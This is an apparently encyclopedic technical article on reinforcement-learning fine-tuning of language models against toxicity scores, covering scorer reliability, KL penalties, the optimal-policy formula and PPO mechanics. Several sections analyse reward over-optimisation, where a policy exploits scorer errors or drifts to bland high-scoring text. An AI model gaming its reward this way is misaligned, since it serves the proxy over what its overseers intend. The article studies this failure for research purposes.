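# Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning of Language Models Against Toxicity Scores

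## Toxicity scores as a training target, and how drift is measured

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning against toxicity scores trains a language model to produce less rude, insulting or hateful text. A separate program, called a toxicity classifier, scores each text the model generates, and training makes texts with scores that indicate low toxicity more likely. Researchers ran most of the published experiments between 2022 and 2024, on GPT-2 (a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019) and other models of similar size. They report how far the toxicity score falls and how far training moves the model from its starting point.

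### How a language model comes to produce toxic text

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Toxicity experiments commonly use nucleus sampling, which limits each draw to the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, and they often stop after 20 tokens. Running the same prompt again usually gives a different continuation, so for a given model each prompt has a distribution of possible toxicity scores rather than a single score.

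The model learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token in a large body of web text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) found that 4.3% of documents in GPT-2's training corpus had a toxicity score of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 2.1% in an open replica of the corpus. At least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents had also been shared on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined. This small share of toxic text was enough for GPT-2 to produce toxic text even without a prompt. The most toxic of 100 unprompted texts had an expected score of 0.65.

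Models can produce toxic text even from harmless prompts. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which each of five unmodified models produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Many of these prompts were themselves toxic. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of", presumably because web text often continues with an insult there. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a much larger model from Google, reports that the toxicity of continuations closely follows that of the prompt, and that even a low-toxicity prompt very probably yields some continuation that most readers would call toxic.

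### What a toxicity score means

Toxicity classifiers are trained on human labels. In 2019 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, published 1,804,874 reader comments, each with the fraction of raters who had called it toxic. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trained a classifier on these data in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic, and as non-toxic if none had. This gave 144,334 toxic and 1,264,764 non-toxic comments. They left the hard cases, roughly 396,000 comments that only a minority of raters had called toxic, out of the toxic/non-toxic task. They then fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained network that converts text into vectors, with an output layer that gives the probability of each label.

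Most of the literature uses a ready-made scorer, Jigsaw's free web service Perspective API. Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make readers leave the conversation, and explains that raters placed comments on a scale from "Very toxic" to "Very healthy". The service's documentation, which a user quotes in a GitHub thread, describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as having the attribute being scored, here toxicity. On that reading, a score of 0.8 means that a reader would probably find the text toxic, not that it is four times as toxic as text scoring 0.2.

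Researchers disagree about whether the score can be read literally as a probability. Gehman and colleagues held that it can, because Jigsaw had calibrated the model. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real body of text. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity when half of all texts are toxic, the same score means only about a 22% chance in a corpus where 3% are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues add that the annotation scheme did not match the published definition, since raters could label a text toxic for rudeness alone or for its expected effect on readers alone.

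Fine-tuning also has these classifiers score text that differs from the text they were trained on. RealToxicityPrompts compared Perspective's judgements with hand labels from three of its own researchers. The two agreed 88% of the time on 100 web documents, with a correlation of 0.83, and 80% of the time on 100 texts generated by GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.65.

The main alternative is an open classifier that researchers can run on their own machines. Hugging Face's tutorial *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* uses a version of RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) fine-tuned on hate speech to separate "neutral" from "toxic" text. Hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a protected group, is narrower than toxicity, so scores from the two kinds of classifier are not interchangeable. Both kinds make systematic errors, such as on harmless sentences that name a minority. Open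 classifiers have the advantage of staying available and unchanged, whereas Perspective API will run only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Why the score needs reinforcement learning

In ordinary language-model training, every position in a text has a correct next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and calculus shows how to change each weight to reduce it. A toxicity score rates a finished text without identifying a correct token at any position, and the model produces that text by random sampling. Suppose a small change to one weight moves the probability of an insult from 0.100 to 0.101. For nearly every random draw, the sampled text and its score stay the same, but occasionally the text changes and the score jumps. Because the score is flat between jumps, it has no slope for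 training to follow. This is why Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, describe scores from such detectors as "not directly differentiable". Perspective API presents a further obstacle because it returns a number but its network is private.

The average score over all possible continuations changes smoothly with the weights, but nobody can compute it because a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows around 10^94 continuations of 20 tokens. Reinforcement learning uses a modest sample of continuations to estimate how to change the weights. Policy-gradient methods, usually PPO (proximal policy optimisation), raise the probability of sampled texts that did better than a baseline. Reward-conditioned methods, of which Quark is the best known, train the model on its own samples, each labelled with how well it scored.

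Both families use the same terms. The policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. The reward is the number that training tries to raise. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), the baseline reward is one minus the Perspective score of the whole output, so harmless text earns close to 1. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, used to measure how far the policy has drifted.

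The usual measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a policy π and a reference model π₀ choosing the next token x,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) ln( π(x) / π₀(x) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

Take a vocabulary of two tokens. After "You are such a", the reference model gives "friend" a probability of 0.9 and "jerk" 0.1; after training, the policy gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Then

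KL(π‖π₀) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.9) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.1) ≈ 0.071 nats.

Swapping the two distributions gives KL(π₀‖π) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ 0.144 nats, twice as much. If the policy never produces "jerk", KL(π‖π₀) is only 0.105 nats, but KL(π₀‖π) is infinite because the reference model still produces the word. PPO's penalty normally uses KL(π‖π₀), estimated from sampled text, whereas Lu and colleagues use KL(π₀‖π) in Quark and compute it exactly at each token.

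A KL penalty reduces the reward by β times the divergence, where β is a weight the researcher chooses. If "friend" gets a reward of 1 and "jerk" 0.2, the change in the example raises the average reward from 0.92 to 0.992, a gain of 0.072. At β = 1, the penalty of 0.071 cancels nearly all of that gain. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.007, which leaves a net gain of 0.065. Over a longer text, the divergences at successive tokens add up.

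### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

Gehman and colleagues also built the standard test. They took about 100,000 English sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, which averaged 11.7 tokens, as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts were toxic when scored on their own, and 77,000 were not.

For each prompt, the tester draws 25 continuations from the model and scores each one. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. For the smallest GPT-2, Gehman and colleagues measured an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 and a toxicity probability of 0.88 on toxic prompts, compared with 0.51 and 0.48 on non-toxic ones. Later work, such as *On the Low-Rank Parametrization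 of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024), still takes the maximum over 25 samples, usually on a fixed subset of 10,000 prompts.

Both metrics describe the worst of k sampled continuations, so they increase with k. Suppose each continuation independently has a 2.6% chance of being toxic, and that toxic continuations score 0.8 and the rest score 0.2. The chance of at least one toxic continuation among k is then 1 − 0.974^k, and the expected maximum score is 0.2 plus 0.6 times that chance.

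| Continuations per prompt | Toxicity probability | Expected maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The model is the same in every row. The last row comes close to GPT-2's real figures on non-toxic prompts, so an alarming toxicity probability of 0.48 is compatible with a model whose individual continuations are almost all harmless. (The true rate per continuation must be somewhat above 2.6%, since real prompts differ in risk.)

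This has already distorted comparisons. Gehman and colleagues tested PPLM, a slow method that steers a model during generation, with only 10 continuations per prompt, and listed it beside methods tested with 25. PPLM scored 0.32 and 0.17 on non-toxic prompts, which looks like a large improvement on GPT-2's 0.51 and 0.48, but not when compared with the row for 10 samples. In the comparison that Lu and colleagues report, which uses the large GPT-2 and takes the maximum over 25 continuations, PPLM scores 0.520, hardly better than the unmodified model's 0.527.

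Published scores can also differ for reasons other than sample count. Faal and colleagues drew 20 continuations per prompt and measured an expected maximum toxicity of 0.357 for the same small GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts. This is well below 0.51, and five fewer samples cannot explain a gap of that size. Their own selection of prompts may explain part of it, but a change in the scorer is also a likely cause. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts data with Perspective in February 2023 and found that the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The score for the phrase "Are you developing an IoT product" had fallen from 0.78 to 0.02. They also rescored the unchanged published outputs of UDDIA, a detoxification method only a few months old, and its expected maximum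 toxicity dropped from 0.332 to 0.236.

HELM, a benchmark that ranks many language models, draws five continuations per prompt, so its figures are on yet another scale. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its stored outputs, one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd out of 37 in the ranking by share of toxic text. Toxicity figures can therefore be compared only if they share the same prompts, sample count, generation settings and scorer version, which in practice mostly means they come from the same experiment.

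### Stand-ins for drift

A policy can reach a low toxicity score by producing gibberish. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) notes in its appendix that a KL penalty was important for avoiding this. Papers in this area therefore also report some measure of how else the model changed.

The most common measure of drift is perplexity, which is computed by running the output through a second, usually larger language model. One averages the negative logarithm of the probability that this judging model gives each token, then raises e to that average. A perplexity of 11 means that the judging model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. Lu and colleagues report 11.31 for the large GPT-2, with the still larger GPT2-XL as judge. A perplexity can only be interpreted relative to the judging model, and the judge can vary even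 within one paper. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* uses GPT2-XL for GPT-2 outputs and a different model, OLMo, for outputs from the LLaMA family.

Text can have low perplexity and still be bad, because perplexity measures only how predictable the text is. One of the broken outputs that Faal and colleagues print repeats "the relationship with" over and over. Once such a loop is under way, a judging model assigns a high probability to each further token. If the first five tokens of a text have a probability of 0.02 each and the next fifteen, caught in a loop, have 0.9 each, the text's perplexity is about 2.9, far lower than that of GPT-2's normal prose.

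Counting distinct n-grams detects this failure. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the measure, often written dist-2 or dist-3, divides the number of different n-grams by the length of the text. A four-token phrase repeated five times contains only four different pairs in 20 tokens, so its dist-2 is 0.2, compared with the 0.85 that Lu and colleagues report for GPT-2 large. The measure misses incoherent text, because a string of random words rarely repeats a pair and so scores close to the maximum. Using it with perplexity exposes both repetition and incoherence. Neither measure would show that a model had begun to avoid discussing religion if its text remained fluent and varied.

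Measured KL is the only one of these measures that compares the policy with its own starting point. Researchers estimate it by sampling continuations from the policy and averaging ln(π/π₀) over them. Faal and colleagues set a target of 18 nats for continuations of up to 20 tokens. Summed over a whole continuation, 18 nats means that the policy typically gives its own text about 66 million times the probability that the reference model would, or roughly two and a half times per token. KL combines every kind of change, so removing insults and losing a subject can produce the same number. It also rises little when a rare kind of text disappears. If 1% of the reference model's continuations are in some dialect and the policy stops producing them but keeps everything else in proportion, KL(π‖π₀) rises by only 0.01 nats.

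## What theory predicts about the trained model

A short formula gives the probability that each text would have if training with a KL penalty fully optimized its objective. The formula uses the text's reward, its probability under the reference model and the penalty weight β. Real training only approaches this optimum, but the formula shows how the probabilities of toxic text and other text change as the penalty gets weaker.

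### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference model writes the continuation y, π(y) the probability that the policy does, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where both sums run over all possible continuations. The first sum is the average reward and the second is KL(π‖π₀).

Without the KL penalty, the best policy writes the highest-scoring continuation every time, because expected reward is an average of the continuations' scores and cannot exceed the highest one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would be optimal even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In practice, training stops well short of that point, and the collapse shows up as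 repetitive and less fluent text, which they trace through earlier work on translation, summarisation and dialogue.

With the penalty, the optimum is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ).

Each text keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls this the "reward-tilted reference". To see why it is the optimum, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β ln( π*(y)/π₀(y) ) + β ln Z. Substituting this into J makes π₀ cancel and leaves

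J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result this way. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) instead sets derivatives to zero, which also shows that r(y) − β ln( π(y)/π₀(y) ) has the same value for every text at the optimum. Moving a little probability from one text to another therefore does not improve the objective.

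The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over texts and that training finds the best one. Neither assumption holds exactly, because a network with a fixed number of weights may be unable to represent π*, and training learns only from the texts it samples. A continuation that the reference model writes once in a billion times could have most of the probability under π* without being sampled during training.

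### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule turns a prior (the probabilities before some evidence) into a posterior (the probabilities after) by multiplying each prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescaling. The formula for π* has the same form, and Korbak and colleagues interpret the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and the trained model as the posterior.

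Suppose the reward r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is non-offensive, and β is 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, and the ideal trained model, π*, has exactly the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being non-offensive. Filtering the reference model's texts, keeping each with probability exp(r), would give the same distribution without any training.

Toxicity experiments often use the score itself as the reward, without the logarithm. The factor exp(r/β) is then no longer the probability that a text is harmless, so the Bayesian interpretation is only an analogy, in which β sets the strength of the evidence. Halving β squares the factor, which is like counting the same evidence twice. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty gives a modest update, and a very weak one is equivalent to treating the evidence as certain. With a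 score between 0 and 1, the relative odds of two texts can change by a factor of at most e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They reason that reward maximisation degenerates without a KL term, while methods that minimise divergence from a chosen target distribution work well and are not reinforcement learning. But maximising reward with a KL penalty is mathematically equivalent to minimising such a divergence, so the same objective can go under either name. The Bayesian description is most useful for distinguishing a wrong target distribution, where the score misses something people care about, from training that fails to reach the target.

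They also acknowledge that their account did not explain a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that the average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. The formula for π* gives such a relation for small departures from the reference model, where the gain is about σ√(2KL) and σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. The formula does not guarantee the relation for larger departures.

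### Three continuations at different values of β

Suppose that only three continuations of a prompt exist. The reference model writes a toxic one with probability 0.20, an ordinary one with probability 0.79 and a bland one with probability 0.01. Their non-toxicity scores (one minus the toxicity score) are 0.10, 0.90 and 0.99, and the reward is the score. The formula then gives these optimal policies:

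| β | Toxic | Ordinary | Bland | KL(policy‖reference), nats | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 79% | 1% | 0 | 0.741 |
| 1 | 10.1% | 88.7% | 1.2% | 0.04 | 0.820 |
| 0.1 | 0.008% | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.23 | 0.903 |
| 0.05 | 0.000003% | 92.9% | 7.1% | 0.29 | 0.906 |
| 0.02 | almost 0 | 46.7% | 53.3% | 1.87 | 0.948 |
| 0.01 | almost 0 | 1.0% | 99.0% | 4.51 | 0.989 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 100% | 4.61 | 0.990 |

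At β = 0.1, the toxic continuation is almost gone, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.23 nats. Nearly all of that is needed to remove the toxic text, since dropping it and keeping the other two continuations in proportion gives a KL of −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. Reducing β to 0.01 adds another 4.3 nats, about 95% of the total, even though there is almost no toxicity left to remove. The extra divergence comes from replacing ordinary text with bland text, which raises the mean score by 0.09.

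This order follows from the gaps between the scores. The toxic text scores 0.80 below the ordinary one, so at β = 0.1 its odds relative to the ordinary text fall by a factor of e^8, or about 3,000. The bland text scores only 0.09 above the ordinary one, so its odds rise by a factor of e^0.9, or about 2.5. If the penalty is weak enough, the small gap shifts the odds as much as the large gap does at β = 0.1. Different scores would change the thresholds but not the order, as long as toxic text scores far below harmless text and harmless texts score close together.

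The second condition often fails because classifiers give poor scores to some harmless sentences, for instance ones that name a minority. If such a sentence scores 0.60 and an otherwise similar one scores 0.90, then at β = 0.1 the first sentence's probability relative to the second falls by 95%. The formula therefore predicts that training at a β that removes insults will also reduce harmless text about minorities.

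These figures are for training that runs to completion. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit KL penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping once the policy reaches a given KL, so a run with a tiny β that stops early may never get close to the figures at the bottom of the table.

### The two directions of KL

The literature calls PPO's usual penalty, KL(policy‖reference), the reverse KL, and Quark's, KL(reference‖policy), the forward KL. The reverse KL averages ln(π/π₀) over text that the policy writes, so text the policy has stopped writing no longer enters the average. The forward KL averages ln(π₀/π) over text that the reference model writes, so text that only the policy writes hardly enters it. Three changes to a model show how much this matters:

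| Change in the policy | KL(policy‖reference) | KL(reference‖policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts toxic text from 20% to 0.01% | 0.22 | 1.34 |
| Stops writing a harmless kind of text that made up 1% | 0.01 | infinite |
| Writes, 5% of the time, a text that the reference model writes once in a billion | 0.84 | 0.05 |

A reverse KL penalty is thus small when the model stops producing toxic text, and just as small when it loses a dialect or a rare subject, but large when it invents strange text that happens to score well. A forward KL penalty is instead small for inventing text and large for removing it, even when the removed text is toxic.

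*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) demonstrates the asymmetry in a simulation. Its policy is a slightly shifted bell curve, except that 5% of its output forms a new cluster six units away. Adding the cluster raises the forward KL from 0.043 to 0.094 and the reverse KL from 0.043 to 0.745. Moving the cluster further away increases only the reverse KL. *ARMOR* (2026) gives evidence about the loss of existing outputs during reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Under a reverse KL penalty, the policy discarded some useful lines of reasoning, its performance fell, and the forward KL grew much larger.

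These costs do not settle what a policy will look like once reward enters the objective. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the optimum for expected reward minus β times the forward KL:

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-continuation example at β = 0.1, this gives 2.2% toxic, 82.0% ordinary and 15.8% bland text. At β = 0.01 the shares are 0.2%, 8.8% and 91.0%. Compared with the reverse KL at β = 0.1, the forward KL leaves about 270 times as much toxic text and still gives the bland text five times the share. A common belief holds that the forward KL protects variety and the reverse KL destroys it. GX-Chen and colleagues trace that belief to cases where the fitted distribution is too simple to match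 its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks, and a language model is far more flexible than that.

Their formula does not describe Quark, whose objective contains no expected reward. Quark imitates samples that carry a reward label, subject to the forward penalty. Setting the derivative of Lu and colleagues' objective to zero for a fixed pool of samples gives, for the next token x after a given beginning,

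π(x) = ( q(x) + β π₀(x) ) / (1 + β),

where q(x) is how often x follows that beginning among samples with the label in question. The result is a weighted average of the best samples and the reference model. At β = 0.05, a token with a reference probability of 0.10 keeps a probability of at least 0.005, even if none of the best samples contains it. This floor limits how completely Quark can remove an insult, and it also protects harmless words. The exact scores matter only through the ranking of samples, so a gap of 0.09 has no exponential effect within one round. Quark repeats the cycle with fresh samples from the updated model, however, and q can move further at each round.

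Neither direction is better for every purpose. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse KL worked better for training on mathematics, probably because the forward KL kept the model's choices more random than the task required. A program can also penalise a different direction from the one its designers intended. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO, a widely used relative of PPO, may in effect have estimated the forward KL although its designers intended the reverse.

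### Errors in the scorer

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near text that the scorer judges reliably. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail completely. They write the reward as V + X, where V is the text's true quality and X is the scorer's error. They consider the case where X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of X exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0 as t grows.

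When the rewards of the reference model's texts have a heavy tail, some policy can reach any given average reward while staying within any KL limit, however small. The proof constructs such a policy by raising the probability of a reward above a high threshold t from p to c/t, where c is a constant. The average reward rises by roughly c or more, while the KL is approximately (c/t) ln(c/(tp)), which shrinks to zero as t grows.

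Suppose the original model's texts have a reward above t with probability p = 1/t³, and the fine-tuned policy raises that probability to c/t, with c = 10. At t = 1,000, the policy writes such texts 1% of the time instead of once in a billion, which raises the average reward by about 15 at a KL of 0.15 nats. At t = 100,000, it writes them only 0.01% of the time, and the average reward rises by the same amount at a KL of 0.0024 nats. If the high rewards come from the scorer's errors, the average quality of the text hardly changes. An exponential tail would prevent such a gain at near-zero KL, because the KL would settle near 10 nats as t grows instead of approaching zero.

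This theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing. The closed-form optimum does not resolve this question, because a heavy tail makes Z infinite for every β. More reassuringly, Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then the true quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero.

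A toxicity score lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot have a heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues state that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the average score can change by at most √(KL/2), which is 0.035 at a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats. A reward equal to the log-odds of the score lacks this protection because it has no upper limit.

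Even then, the tail would have to be heavy in practice. A finite number of possible texts has a finite range of rewards, so the tail can't be strictly heavy, and Kwa and colleagues instead ask whether the rewards look heavy-tailed over the range a model can reach. They examined two open-source reward models, which score the general quality of chatbot answers. For 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the rewards roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences that would get undeservedly high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. This is evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but neither was a toxicity classifier, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

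A bounded score still allows ordinary over-optimisation. Suppose that readers would rate the quality of the toxic continuation at 0.1, the ordinary one at 0.9 and the bland one at 0.3, since the bland one has almost no content. Average quality is 0.73 for the reference model, rises to 0.88 at β = 0.1 and falls to 0.31 at β = 0.01, while the score climbs throughout, from 0.74 to 0.99. Quality falls because the scorer's error depends on the kind of text, which violates the independence assumption behind the reassuring theorem. No tail is involved, and the penalty applies at every step.

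Kwa and colleagues suspect that the same dependence explains why true quality fell in earlier experiments even though the reward models appeared to have light tails. They also show that light-tailed errors do not guarantee unlimited improvement if they average zero at every level of quality but are not independent of it. Independence is implausible for toxicity classifiers because their mistakes cluster around particular words and subjects.

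### The mode-collapse argument

The takeover by bland text at small β is one instance of a broader argument by GX-Chen and colleagues. They contend that the usual objective has an optimum with little variety, so better optimisation would not restore variety. Dividing the formula for one text by the formula for another removes Z and leaves

ln( π*(a)/π*(b) ) = ln( π₀(a)/π₀(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) )/β.

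If two texts are equally likely under the reference model but their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward becomes about 10^43 times as likely as the other at β = 0.001, which *ARMOR* gives as the setting for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. If the rewards are equal but the reference probabilities differ, the ratio between the two texts' probabilities stays the same at any β, so a rare answer never gains on a common one with the same reward.

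When two texts differ in both reward and reference probability, one value of β makes them equally likely. For the ordinary and bland continuations, it is 0.09/ln 79, or about 0.021. The ordinary text is more likely above that value and the bland text below it.

The argument depends on what counts as collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal if every high-reward text has a high probability. That definition suits a search for many different proofs or candidate molecules. A detoxified model, however, should keep harmless texts in roughly their original proportions. Giving every harmless text the same reward would be ideal by that standard, because the optimum would then be the reference model with its toxic part scaled down, and reducing β could not push it towards bland text. That shift comes from small, unwanted differences in score among harmless texts.

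MARA, the remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, would therefore need care here. It picks a likely high-reward text as an anchor and adjusts the rewards of all other texts above a threshold so that the optimum gives each the same probability as the anchor. In the three-continuation example, a threshold of 0.90 would raise the bland text from 1% to about half of the output. This is full variety by their definition, but it is also severe drift from the reference model.

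*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. It correctly proves that the optimum gives a positive probability to everything the reference model could produce, since an exponential is never zero. The paper also concludes that the policy cannot concentrate on a few outputs, but this does not follow from the proof. In the example, at β = 0.01, every continuation has a positive probability, yet the bland one has 99%.

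Researchers also disagree about the cause of this concentration. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward and argues that a KL penalty only counteracts the resulting pressure, with a strength that has to be tuned. This is compatible with the formula, in which concentration increases as β falls. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. For the three continuations, that rule without a KL term would give 5% toxic, 45% ordinary and 50% bland text, so it would also need a strong pull towards the reference model. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that neither direction of KL prevents a model from losing strategies, but its proof relies on approximations that hold only for small learning steps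 and a limited stretch of training.

Experiments outside toxicity suggest that a sufficiently strong penalty can preserve variety if the reference model already had it. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with six values of β between 0.001 and 0.3. On the PantryPlan task, the starting model scored 0.91 on a diversity index, and training at β = 0.3 kept the score at 0.93, with a success rate of 0.83 within eight attempts. On a mathematical task, the same β reduced that success rate to 0.21, compared with 0.82 for a method that replays earlier solutions. Detoxification resembles PantryPlan in that the starting model already writes mostly harmless and varied text, so a fairly strong penalty should hinder it less than it hinders a model that has to learn new mathematics.

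## Policy-gradient training: how PPO works and what it achieved

The formula for π* describes the policy that training with a KL penalty would end at. Policy-gradient methods move towards that policy in small steps, learning only from texts that the current policy generates. In each step of PPO, the training program samples a batch of continuations, scores them, subtracts the KL penalty, works out which continuations did better or worse than expected, and adjusts the weights.

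### Sampling, scoring and the KL charge

Each training step begins with a batch of prompts, usually from RealToxicityPrompts. The policy samples a continuation for each prompt, and the program stores the probability the policy gave each of its tokens. The scorer gives each finished continuation a single number, r.

Next, the program computes the probability that the frozen reference model gives to the same tokens. The reward for the whole continuation becomes

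R = r − β Σ ln( π(xₜ) / π₀(xₜ) ),

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over all positions. Averaged over many samples, the sum estimates KL(π‖π₀).

The KL penalty can be negative for a single token, which raises that token's reward. In the earlier example, the reference model gives "friend" a probability of 0.9 and "jerk" 0.1, and the policy now gives them 0.99 and 0.01. At β = 0.1, "friend" loses about 0.01 and "jerk" gains 0.23, so their rewards change from 1 and 0.2 to 0.99 and 0.43. The increase for "jerk" grows as the policy makes the word less likely.

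Many of these experiments used TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), a Hugging Face software library that uses this log ratio by default. According to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation, users can also choose an estimator called k3, which is π₀/π − 1 + ln(π/π₀) for each sampled token. It has the same average as the log ratio but is never negative.

The weight β need not stay fixed. Faal and colleagues started at 0.1 and adjusted it after each update according to

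β ← β (1 + 0.1e), where e = KL/18 − 1, limited to the range from −0.1 to 0.1.

When the measured KL exceeds the target of 18 nats, β rises by at most 1% per update, so a tenfold increase takes at least 230 updates.

### From rewards to a gradient

The average reward is J = Σ π(y) R(y), summed over all continuations y. The symbol ∇ stands for the slopes with respect to all of the model's weights. Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇ln π(y),

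∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇ln π(y) = E[ R(y) ∇ln π(y) ],

where E is the average over texts that the policy writes. (The KL charge also depends on the weights, but the extra term that this creates averages to zero.) A batch of samples is enough to estimate the right-hand side. It contains the slope of the log-probability, which the network can supply, and only the value of the score, so a scorer that cannot be differentiated causes no difficulty. This estimator is called REINFORCE.

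In its plain form it is very noisy. Most continuations have rewards close to 1, and even an insult has a small positive reward, so every sampled text becomes more likely. Insults lose ground only because harmless texts gain more. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward fixes this. In the same example, the average reward before training is 0.92. With b = 0.92, "friend" has +0.08 and "jerk" −0.72, so sampling the insult now lowers its probability directly. The baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged because Σ π(y) ∇ln π(y) is the slope of the total probability, which is always 1. The difference between reward and baseline is called the advantage, A, and the gradient becomes

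∇J = E[ Σ Aₜ ∇ln π(xₜ) ],

summed over the positions t.

### Choosing the baseline

Standard PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward still to come from the prompt and the tokens so far. Let V(t) be its prediction just before token t, and Rₜ the reward at that token, which is the KL charge plus, at the last token, the score. The surprise at each token is δₜ = Rₜ + V(t+1) − V(t), and the advantage adds up the surprises from that token onwards with shrinking weights:

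Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose the prediction falls from 0.92 to 0.2 when the policy writes "jerk". That token has a surprise of −0.72, and the harmless words after it have advantages near zero. Words just before it also get negative advantages. With TRL's default λ of 0.95, the preceding token's advantage is about −0.68. Estimating advantages for each token requires another large network, whose predictions are poor early in training.

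Faal and colleagues avoided the value model by borrowing a method from image captioning. For each prompt, their program also produces the greedy continuation, which takes the most probable token at every position, and uses its reward as the baseline:

A = R(sampled continuation) − R(greedy continuation).

When the greedy continuation's reward is the baseline, every token in a sampled continuation has the same advantage, so training lowers the probability of the harmless words in a toxic sentence along with the insult. The greedy continuation may also be unrepresentative of the samples. If it scores 0.97 while samples average 0.92, most samples have a negative advantage. This adds noise to the gradient but does not bias it.

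Two other methods compare several continuations of the same prompt. In RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), the baseline for each continuation is the average reward of the others. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the whole group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The table applies both rules to two groups of four continuations, leaving out the KL penalty.

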